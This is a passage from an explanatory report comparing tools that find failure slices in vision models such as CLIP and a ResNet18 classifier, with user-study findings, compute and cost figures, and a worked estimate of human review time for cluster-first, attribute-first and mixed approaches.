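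A picture that ranks above 90% of the others for "CEO" and above 60% for "person" scores 0.30. The program clusters pictures that look alike and have similar scores, and the user combines clusters into a slice. The user can then ask for similar-looking clusters with scores of the opposite sign. In one example, a slice meant to represent people with glasses contained masculine-looking people and had a positive score, while a cluster of feminine-looking people with glasses had a negative score. Without the second cluster, a user might have concluded that CLIP associates glasses in general with CEOs.

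In a study with 22 people, Slyman and colleagues compared VLSlice with a plain list of pictures sorted by the same score. They report that VLSlice helped people build varied and coherent slices quickly. The plain list had no clusters, search or recommendations, so we can't tell which of these helped. Neither this study nor the VISLIX study compared its tool with an attribute-first one, and the AdaVision study compared only two versions of the same tool.

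### Machine time and money

Computing takes little time by comparison. HiBug2 takes about 6 seconds to tag one image for every attribute. Tagging 10,000 images one after another would take nearly 17 hours, but with 50 parallel threads the whole process takes about 30 minutes. Tagging accounts for more than 95% of that time, but the developer only has to do it once per dataset. Updating the slices for a later version of the model takes a few seconds.

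Ghosh and colleagues report spending about $28 on language models for LADDER across all the network designs and training methods in their experiments. The cost was low partly because the language model only read text. The $28 doesn't include the cost of producing captions, and the radiologists' reports already existed. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, $28 pays for about 34 minutes of human review.

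### A worked review budget

The table gives the estimated human time needed to review the ResNet18 bear classifier with each approach. Every number in italics is an assumption. The time for mixed methods is based on LADDER.

| Task | Cluster-first | Attribute-first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the attribute list | – | *30* min | – |
| Checking tags | – | *100* images × *1* min = 100 min | – |
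| Naming clusters | *20* clusters × *2* people × *4* min = 160 min | – | – |
| Reading and merging | – | 1,086 slices × *5* s = 90 min | *25* hypotheses × *5* s = 2 min |
| Checking on new images | *32* descriptions × *80* images × *3* s = 128 min | *32* merged slices × *80* images × *3* s = 128 min | *25* hypotheses × *80* images × *3* s = 100 min |
| Deciding what to fix | *30* min | *30* min | *30* min |
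| Total | 318 min | 378 min | 132 min |

Some of these assumptions are based on the studies. The 20 clusters, four for each of five classes, follow Johnson and colleagues' design. Their students took between 2.5 and 4.6 minutes per slice, including the instructions. Their results imply that two people would give equivalent descriptions of a cluster about 40% of the time, so two people describing 20 clusters would produce about 32 different descriptions. The figure of 80 images is the most that the researchers inspected for any description. The total of 25 hypotheses is based on five per class, as in LADDER's published examples.

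The one-hour difference between the cluster-first and attribute-first totals is too small to mean much. The attribute-first total depends mainly on how many slices remain after the developer merges the original 1,086. If 100 remained instead of 32, it would rise to about 11 hours. Checking all 1,086 separately would take 72 hours. The mixed approach is quickest because it starts with a short list, but that list may leave out more failures.

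Attribute-first methods take less review time per model when a developer tests several models on the same images, because the attribute list and tag checks carry over. A second model with a list of the same length would take about 248 minutes. A cluster-first review would have to start again and take another 318 minutes. After two models, the totals would be almost equal, at 626 minutes for attribute-first and 636 for cluster-first.

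The time spent per real failure also depends on how many descriptions are correct. If Domino's 73% applied here, about 23 of the 32 descriptions would be correct, at about 14 minutes each. At PlaneSpot's 49%, about 16 would be correct, at about 20 minutes each. HiBug2 has no comparable figure because nobody has checked a sample of its slices in the same way.
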